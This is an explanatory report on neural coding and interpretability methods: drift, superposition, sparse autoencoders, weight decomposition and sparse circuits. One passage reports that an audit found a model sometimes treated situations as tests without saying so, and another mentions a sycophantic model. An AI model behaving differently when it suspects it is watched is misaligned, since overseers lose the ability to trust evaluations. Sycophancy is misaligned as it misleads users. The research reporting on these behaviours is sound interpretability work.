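A network may carry information it doesn't use because it has no need to erase what an earlier layer computed. Barez and colleagues mention such "leftover" information as a reason for caution about probes. A good decoder therefore shows that information is available, but only an intervention can show that the network depends on it. Even an intervention may not show what role the information plays.

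### When the active neurons change

Neuroscientists who record from the same animal for days or weeks often find that a familiar stimulus gradually comes to activate a different set of neurons, although the animal behaves as before. They call this representational drift, and it means that a decoder that works today may fail next month. Artificial networks in ordinary use have no close parallel, because their weights stay fixed and the same input produces the same activations.

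Researchers disagree about what causes drift. It may come from changes in the network, as synapses form and disappear or the animal continues to learn. But part of it may reflect changes in what the animal is doing. Suppose that neuron A fires 5 spikes for a certain film, plus another 5 if the animal is running, and that neuron B always fires 8. If the animal runs one day and sits still the next, A is more active on the first day and B is more active on the second, even though neither neuron's response to the film has changed.

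*Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* examines this possibility in recordings of animals that watched the same film many times. In the example sessions, the animals ran very little during the first block of viewings and behaved quite differently in the second. A decoder trained on the first block to predict behaviour from neural activity performed very poorly on the second, because the first block contained too little running for it to learn how running affects the neurons. If an animal runs on one day and rests on another, the same lack of data makes it hard to tell whether drift comes from the difference in running or from a lasting change in the network. Comparing periods of similar behaviour on both days would help, because any drift that remained would need another explanation, such as a change in synapses or in an unmeasured aspect of behaviour.

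Drift can occur without changing what the activity encodes. If a later neuron adds the signals from A and B, the total stays the same when A weakens by as much as B strengthens. A researcher who had recorded only A would see the information fade while the animal continued to use it. If the total did change, the later neuron's synapses would also have to change to keep its response the same.

### Is "coding" the right idea?

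The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a more basic objection, that a "neural code" is usually a correlation seen from the experimenter's point of view (*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, 2018; *Neural coding*, a 2019 reply to his critics). The experimenter chooses a stimulus, measures the spikes and works out how the two correspond. The brain has only the spikes, with no separate list of stimuli to compare them with.

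Brette argues that a response depends on details of the experiment that the response doesn't convey. In the example of the two direction neurons, suppose a dimmer stimulus halves r₁ from 15 to 7.5. An observer who had studied only bright stimuli would infer a direction about 104 degrees to one side or the other, when it is still 60. Another of Brette's arguments is that a code means something only to a reader who already knows what its symbols stand for. If the brain needed such a reader, we would have to explain how the reader understands the code. Brette also objects that coding suggests a one-way chain from stimulus to response, whereas neurons affect one another in loops and an animal's actions change what it senses.

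His clearest example is the heart, whose cells fire faster when a person runs faster. An observer can estimate running speed from that firing, but few people would say that the cells encode speed. Anyone who defines encoding as correlation or decodability has to explain why they don't.

Several of the critics Brette answers defended the idea of a neural code. One argued that neuroscientists should ask what the brain could decode, instead of what the experimenter can. Brette responded that a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, and the brain doesn't turn spikes back into properties of the stimulus. The philosopher Justin Garson argued that the idea of a code allowed Edgar Adrian, a pioneer of nerve recording, to ask how neural activity relates to the senses. Brette answered that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other.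 He accepts that talk of communication can suit the first stages of sensation, such as the conversion of light into signals in the eye. A researcher can also study one connection within a loop without claiming that the whole system is a chain.

I think the best reply is to include use in the definition of encoding. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) interpret activity patterns as having the function of conveying information, and cite the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Nicholas Shea. Pohl and colleagues list being "functional", or used elsewhere in the brain, as one of four dimensions of representation. On this view, the heart cells don't encode running speed, because their firing drives the heartbeat but nothing uses it as information about speed. This definition doesn't require an inner reader who understands the code. In the fly's compass, the steering cells only need to turn the fly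 differently depending on where the bump of activity is. Brette's criticism still applies to the many studies that call something a code after showing only that an observer can decode it.

Defining encoding by use leaves some cases unresolved. Pohl and colleagues exclude imagined things and goals from their account because these can occur regardless of the state of the world. Someone who imagines a face may have neural activity that represents a face, but that activity carries no information about whether a face is present.

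How the brain uses activity may also not settle exactly what the activity encodes. In a standard example from philosophy, a frog has cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots and make it snap at them. In a pond, most such spots are flies, and flies are food, so the cells might encode "fly", "food" or "small dark moving spot". If the frog snaps at a pellet rolled past it, it has made a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third. A researcher who knew every connection and spike involved would still have to decide whether to call this a mistake.

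## Why single artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things

Artificial networks are the natural place to test the fourth premise, that a short, true account of how a network works is hard to find even when researchers have complete data and can intervene freely.

Some parts of these networks are easy to explain. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the connections of a car-detecting neuron in the image network InceptionV1, whose inputs include neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each detector works at every position in the picture, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grids show that the car neuron responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the input neurons detect can therefore tell from the weights how the neuron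 detects a car.

In the next layer, cars activate several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than another pure car detector. A neuron further on responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it responds to each of these rather than to something subtle they have in common. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings.

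Olah and colleagues proposed that the network saved neurons by storing the car feature in superposition, on neurons that also respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish the two.

### Three features in two neurons

When a network uses superposition to represent more features than it has neurons, each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of values across the neurons. Each feature involves many neurons, and because the directions overlap, each neuron helps represent many features, as in the population codes of brains.

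Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks that squeeze a list of features into fewer neurons and then try to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the features, h lists the values of the neurons, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. Each feature's readout is an ordinary artificial neuron whose weights are the numbers in that feature's direction. It computes a weighted sum of the values in h, called the dot product of the direction with h.

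Suppose there are two neurons, no bias, and three features with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

These three arrows each have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
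| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is exact, because the other two features' totals are −0.5, which the readout sets to zero. When two are active, each lowers the other's total by 0.5, so both appear at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the neurons' activity is the same as when no feature is active.

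In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions for red, green and blue. In their example, a dark red and a salmon pink give the neurons identical values. But they add that no two colours can be confused if each contains at most two of the three. So when only A and B are active, the neurons still carry exact information about both, and the simple readout produces the wrong strengths.

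The example also shows why one weight no longer has one meaning. A neuron in the next layer that detects B needs a weight of −0.5 from neuron 1 and 0.87 from neuron 2. Through the −0.5 weight, A inhibits the new neuron, while B and C push it towards firing because they make neuron 1 negative. A researcher who knows only that neuron 1 responds most strongly to A might miss the second effect. To tell what the new neuron detects, the researcher needs both weights and the three directions. In a toy network those directions are the columns of W, but a real network's file contains no list of its features.

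### Why rare features make sharing worthwhile

Suppose that each of the three features is active with probability p, independently of the others, and has strength 1 when active. The network could give A and B a neuron each and drop C. Its best constant guess for C is then p, and the average squared error is p(1 − p). If the three features share the neurons instead, errors occur only when two or three are active at once. Two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), for a total squared error of 0.5, and three with probability p³, for an error of 3. The average error is

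1.5p² + 1.5p³

which is smaller than p(1 − p) whenever p is below one third. If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, sharing cuts the error from 0.0099 to about 0.00015. If each is active half the time, sharing raises it from 0.25 to 0.56.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that behaved in much the same way, with two neurons for five features of unequal importance. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same middle stage, in which directions overlap but the network still drops some features. Networks without the step that turns negative totals into zeros never used superposition, because any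 overlap adds more error than it removes.

Many features of real data are rare in this sense. Few words in a large body of text relate to Martin Luther King, one of the examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

Larger layers have far more room for sharing. In a layer of m neurons, only m directions can be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. If n directions share the layer, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

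√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three features in two neurons this is 0.5, as in the example, and for 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons it is only 0.03, although a real arrangement might not reach the limit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitable directions, a simple readout can almost always identify which features are active if the number of active features is at most on the order of m/log n.

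### Searching for features with sparse autoencoders

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to find its directions without knowing how many there are or what they represent. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z = max(0, Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

The columns of D are the directions, and z gives the strength of each. Researchers adjust E, D, c and d to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

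‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activity. The second is a penalty that favours using few directions at low strengths. In the example above, feature B gives the neurons the values −0.5 and 0.87. A list that includes B's own direction can reproduce these values with a penalty of λ. A list that has only the two neurons' own directions, positive and negative, needs two entries, and the penalty is 1.37λ. The penalty therefore tends to favour the true directions. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

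*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes. One layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B produces 2,304 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The paper's autoencoders for that layer had 73,728 directions and used 80 to 320 of them at a time. Training one took 500 million tokens and about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

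The result is a list of unlabelled directions. To label one, researchers usually ask a language model to describe passages in which that direction is active, then test the description on other passages. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 passages in which the direction was active and 100 in which it was not, and scored how well a model could distinguish them using only the description. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. Some labels scored much higher, including one for adverbs of frequency like "often", which scored 0.99. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend harder tests, with passages chosen to expose errors in the description and checks that it doesn't fit similar directions equally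 well.

### How far two searches agree

If the features belong to the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activity should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other autoencoder, both in its direction and in what activated it. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, with autoencoders of about 33,000 features, 42 percent were shared. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that another would find. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others, and some of these had accurate labels.

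In a larger and more encouraging comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the older model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10 percent in almost none. More training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The two results are less contradictory than they look because this study used a smaller model, a shorter list of features and a looser test, which compared only the directions and let several features share a match.

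The unstable features were also active less often, and removing four times as many of them did far less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. Many responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they spanned much the same space. We would expect this if activity varied freely within a plane. Any two perpendicular axes would describe the plane equally well, so each run could produce a different pair.

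Features can also depend on how long the list is. A feature in a short list may split into several narrower ones in a longer list. The penalty also causes a related defect called absorption. If one feature stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", using both for "lion" incurs a larger penalty than using only the second. The general feature is then inactive for a word that it should cover, and its label is wrong in a way that is easy to miss. However, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that many features of small autoencoders reappeared in all the larger ones, across lists of 512 to 131,072 features. That study used two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for purposes such as search, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

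### Good scores from partly random features

Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are the network's own, since every run could make the same mistake. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. They found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well even when most of its directions are wrong. All four types reproduced about 71 percent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

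For real activity, nobody has a list of true directions to compare with. The same team instead made autoencoders in which some parts stayed at their random starting values or close to them. In one version, each direction had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Two unrelated directions among 2,304 numbers typically have a dot product of about 0.02.)

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
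|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted edit to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The trained features may still be better in ways that these tests don't measure. Stability is a slightly better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their comparison on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the stable features largely disappeared.

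The missing variation is a separate problem. If researchers replace a layer's activity with the autoencoder's version, the model computes with whatever the autoencoder got wrong, and its behaviour changes. They can avoid this by adding the error back and changing only the feature of interest:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This keeps the model working, but part of its activity then remains in the calculation without any explanation.

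### What the method has achieved on large models

Sparse autoencoders have still been useful. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Early work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites the method's use in debugging deployed models and in finding possible biomarkers that a biological model had learned.

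The autoencoder method works best when researchers don't know what they are looking for. When they do, simpler methods often match or beat it. In one test in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the goal was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. The simple method took the model's average activity for that language, subtracted a comparison average and added the difference to the model's activity. It scored 84.5 on a measure that combined using the right language with giving a relevant answer, while the same calculation with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

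Some newer tools do without lists of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported these findings. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description may still be false.

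### Are directions the right units?

Some of the defects may arise because researchers look for single directions where a network uses curves or surfaces. Bhalla and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the activity for days of the week lies around a loop, and that temperatures, ages and colours also form smooth curves or surfaces. Moving the activity from the typical pattern for Wednesday towards Thursday's changed the model's answers smoothly, so the shape affects behaviour. An autoencoder tends to cover such a loop with many features, each active over a short stretch. The loop can be divided in many ways, which would explain why features split and why runs disagree. Strengthening one feature pushes the activity off the loop, which would explain why doing so often works badly. Groups of features might therefore be better units than single ones, and Bhalla and colleagues present a method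 for finding these groups based on which features tend to be active together.

A more radical objection is that neurons were the right units after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata says he and Olah misread the car circuit. If the dog neurons had stored "car" in superposition, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination of neurons, and he reports that none do. If a network encodes something only when it uses it, the combination never encoded cars in the way *Zoom In* proposed.

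Cammarata attributes most of InceptionV1's confusing neurons to faults in its design. He retrained it with later improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He thinks most of the remaining neurons with several meanings acquired them by broadening their role during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

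Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting their positive and negative values separately, and that 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an earlier model. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the standard for success have changed. He also warns that the new figure depends on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as one job.

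Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, finds that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

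Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, in a layer of two neurons, features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each affect both neurons. But the directions are perpendicular, so a readout recovers each feature exactly even when both are active.

Language models probably still have superposition even if each neuron responds to only one thing. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and they all add their output to a shared running total of only 4,096 numbers, so their output directions have to overlap. Autoencoders are often trained on this running total, where the case for superposition is much stronger than it is for the neurons themselves.

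If the new results hold up, the claim that a network's basic units have no meaning people can state is no longer a reason to accept the fourth premise, that a short account is hard to find. The results still don't provide a short account, because 459,000 labels make a long list and don't describe how the neurons work together. The car circuit is also some evidence for the premise. Its discoverers had every weight and could run any experiment, yet about seven years passed before one of them concluded that they had misread it.

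## Working out a computation from an artificial network's weights

A network uses its weights to turn one pattern of activity into the next, and labels for neurons or features don't explain how. Some researchers therefore try to interpret the weights directly. Their first difficulty is that the weights aren't already divided into meaningful parts.

### Why a list of weights has no obvious parts

Many different weight files describe the same network. Suppose a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, has 10 neurons. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves numbers around in the file without changing what the network computes. The 10 neurons can be ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and each order generally gives a different list of weights for the same function. For 1,000 neurons, the number of orders has 2,568 digits.

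The size of a weight can be arbitrary too. If a neuron returns its total when that is positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. A weight of 4 in one network can therefore have the same effect as a weight of 2 in another. Researchers can calculate the exact difference between two weight files, but even a large difference may not affect what the networks do.

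Changing a weight can also affect a neuron's output for some inputs and not others. The neuron from the start of this report has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. If the second weight changes to −2, the output for inputs of 1 and 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.5. For inputs of 0.5 and 1, the output stays at zero because the total is negative both before and after the change.

Individual weights might still have meanings of their own. To test this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered. The rule passed if, on new text, using the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least three-quarters of its effect, and using it everywhere else preserved no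 more than a quarter. In two small, ordinary language models, only 1.5 percent and 0.4 percent of the sampled weights reliably had a rule that passed. Even those rules describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

If single weights are the wrong parts, researchers have to find better ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It starts with the table, or matrix, of weights between two sets of neurons and writes it as a sum:

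W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It takes the dot product of the incoming activity with one direction, V, and adds that multiple of another direction, U, to the output. Δ is the remainder that makes the sum equal the original weights, and training keeps it small.

The same matrix can be written as many such sums. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be split by output neuron, with one part that reads (3, 1) and writes to the first neuron and another that reads (1, 3) and writes to the second. It can also be split into a part P that reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 2), and a part Q that reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1). Both pairs add up to the original matrix.

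Now suppose the network only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). P alone gives the correct output for the first input, (4, 4), because Q contributes nothing. Q alone gives the correct output for the second, (2, −2). If we split the matrix by neuron instead, we would need both parts for each input. P and Q therefore give a simpler description, but only because of the inputs the network receives, not because of anything in the matrix itself.

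The method looks for parts like P and Q by training on real text. For every token, a second network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the part should be removable for that token without changing the model's predictions, and a value of 1 means it must stay. Training penalises high importance, so it favours sums in which each token needs few parts. An extra penalty on parts that are often needed encourages the separation of unrelated jobs into different parts.

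To test the importance values, the training program multiplies each part by a number m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1

and compares the model's predictions with the original ones. A part with an importance of 0 can thus be absent, present or anything in between. In some tests the values of m are random. In others, an algorithm searches for the combination that does the most damage, which is why the method is called adversarial.

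Removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would be too easy a test. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, even though the network uses both and removing either alone would change the result. A decomposition could even contain a separate part for every sentence in its training text, each designed to produce the right answer for that sentence alone. These parts would pass the easy test despite having nothing to do with how the model works, but they would fail the harder test of removing only some of the unneeded parts, because the parts left in for other sentences would spoil the answer.

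### Results in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were used in the end. Each token needed 205 of these on average. The table compares the original model with versions built from the parts. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted as well as each version.

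| Version | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed parts therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they lose what it learned in most of its training. The decomposition also does worse on the worst-case test as the search for damaging combinations gets longer. After 20 steps of searching, its predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every combination, since a long enough search can exploit tiny random effects of parts that hardly matter, but they haven't settled how much it should withstand.

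When the researchers increased the limit on the number of parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas features from sparse autoencoders tend to split when the list gets longer. The parts did change with different random starts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report that matching parts from two runs had an average similarity of 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions, where 1 means identical. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because a mechanism that needs several parts can be split in many equivalent ways.

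The method was especially informative about attention. A transformer's attention layer consists of several heads, each of which takes information from earlier tokens according to how well their "keys" match a "query" from the current token. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time. In the second layer of this model, the decomposition found one query part and one key part, both nearly always active, that together directed attention to the previous token across several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Someone who treated the heads as the model's parts would have missed this, because one head gave about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token and so looked like the one responsible.

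### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction by searching for the smallest set of parts that could produce it. When they removed everything else, six parts were enough, and these formed two routes.

The first route starts at "princess". Two parts in the first layer respond to the word, and two parts in the last layer's attention carry information about its female gender to the position of "lost". Removing the last part of this route from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". The second route starts at "lost" and makes pronouns more likely after the verb.

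With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the full model's. But it fell below 0.0005 when the researchers restored the most damaging combination of other parts. The six parts promote "her" but don't suppress the routes that lead to other words. A search that required the prediction to hold up under this harder test kept 150 parts, and nobody has explained what all of them do. With those parts, the probability of "her" under the test was 0.443.

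This is direct evidence for the fourth premise, that a short and true account is hard to find. The short, six-part account leaves out much of what the model does to reach its prediction. The 150-part account leaves out less, but it is long and covers only one word in one sentence. Even this account shows only how strongly one part influences another in that sentence, not the function that relates them.

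For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 parts, 95 of which it also kept in the same positions for the princess sentence. When the researchers ran the model on the princess sentence using only the six main parts from the prince sentence, it predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

If researchers understand a part, they should be able to change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and replaced its write direction with the one for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. Training on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. Training on only 10 had fewer side effects than the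 manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. They had picked an easy case, since the model had several parts devoted to emoticons.

### Decomposing one behaviour at a time

Splitting up a whole model takes a lot of computation, so some researchers look only for the parts behind a chosen behaviour. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied an earlier version of the method to GPT-2 small, using two sentences that the model correctly completed with the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing the parts specific to either athlete made the model less likely to name his sport.

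Training only on the chosen sentences doesn't determine how the parts behave on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey solved this by also training on ordinary text. Their method explains the chosen text with a small number of parts and leaves everything else in one large remainder. The remainder stays on for ordinary text but is turned off for the chosen text, so the parts have to explain that text without it.

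One of the behaviours they chose was predicting CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, in the same four-layer model. Using about 7 percent of the computation that the full decomposition took, they found 1,638 parts. A model made of only these parts predicted CSS much as the original did, but failed at English and every other programming language they tried.

They also tested a 12-layer model that had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to the first line and one specific to the second, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions for most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than reproducing the original predictions, because the parts were never trained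 to work when swapped. But the test covered only two memorised lines, and changing facts a model has learned about the world would probably be harder.

The number of parts also depends on the text researchers choose. For these two lines, the four-layer model's full decomposition used 1,708 parts, while the targeted one found 77. The targeted method can merge parts that always act together on the chosen text, even if they do different jobs elsewhere. It may also miss backup mechanisms. If a model has two ways to produce the same answer, the penalty favours keeping only one, so removing the parts to erase a fact might leave another copy intact.

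### Tying the parts to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) studied larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features* by linking each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activity. One number determines both whether the feature is active and whether the network uses the part. Their method learns to reproduce the matrix's output, so it doesn't have to infer what each part does from changes in the model's final predictions.

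They applied it to one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. To test whether the parts had coherent meanings, they gave a language model four passages in which a part was active and one passage from another part, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 57 percent of the time. With parts from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it succeeded 22 percent of the time, and guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Removing parts also affected the intended features much more selectively than removing random parts did.

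These scores don't show that the parts are closer to how the model works. Cao and colleagues left out the training tests that bring back unneeded parts in damaging combinations, because including them had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Parts can be easy to label without passing those tests. The only whole model they decomposed was GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 parts. In that model, they recovered much of a circuit that earlier researchers had found for deciding which of two people's names should come next in a sentence.

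### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero.

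They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. For equally good predictions, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and nine connections, and it works as follows:

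1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

Removing the rest of the model hardly affected performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely damaged it. This is a short account of what each step does, the kind that is hard to find according to the fourth premise.

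Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.15. With two open brackets in 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. With two in 30 tokens, the average is about 0.07, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

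Individual weights are also easier to interpret in sparse models. In the test by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 15 percent and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably had a short rule. However, the circuits for harder tasks are more complicated. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained.

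Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between their activity. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's prediction too. Researchers might eventually be able to study an ordinary model through a sparse one that is easier to interpret, but the results are preliminary.

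### Asking a language model to read the weights

Interpreting weights takes a lot of work, and language models might be able to do some of it. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" for having a general-purpose language model read and write another network's weights directly. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing network for controlling a simulated car in a single reply, by changing 3.5 percent of the network's weights.

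*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the same model could name the game a small network had learned to play, though the prompt helped considerably by explaining what each input channel represented. The model could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users. It could once it inspected their attention patterns, so it needed information about the networks' activity as well as their weights.

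Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image networks as text. The networks had about 125,000 parameters, and Claude could neither run them nor use a calculator. It did some of the arithmetic well, correctly inferring that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it also named all ten classes in the right order.

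To find out where those names came from, Ahmed changed the order of one network's outputs without otherwise altering what it did. Claude still found the four outputs that stood for vehicles in their new positions. But it named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. Another test used a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 percent accuracy. Claude described its training data as photographs of animals and called the output for trees "frog". Claude had found real structure in the weights, but the meanings it assigned came largely from its memory of a well-known dataset.

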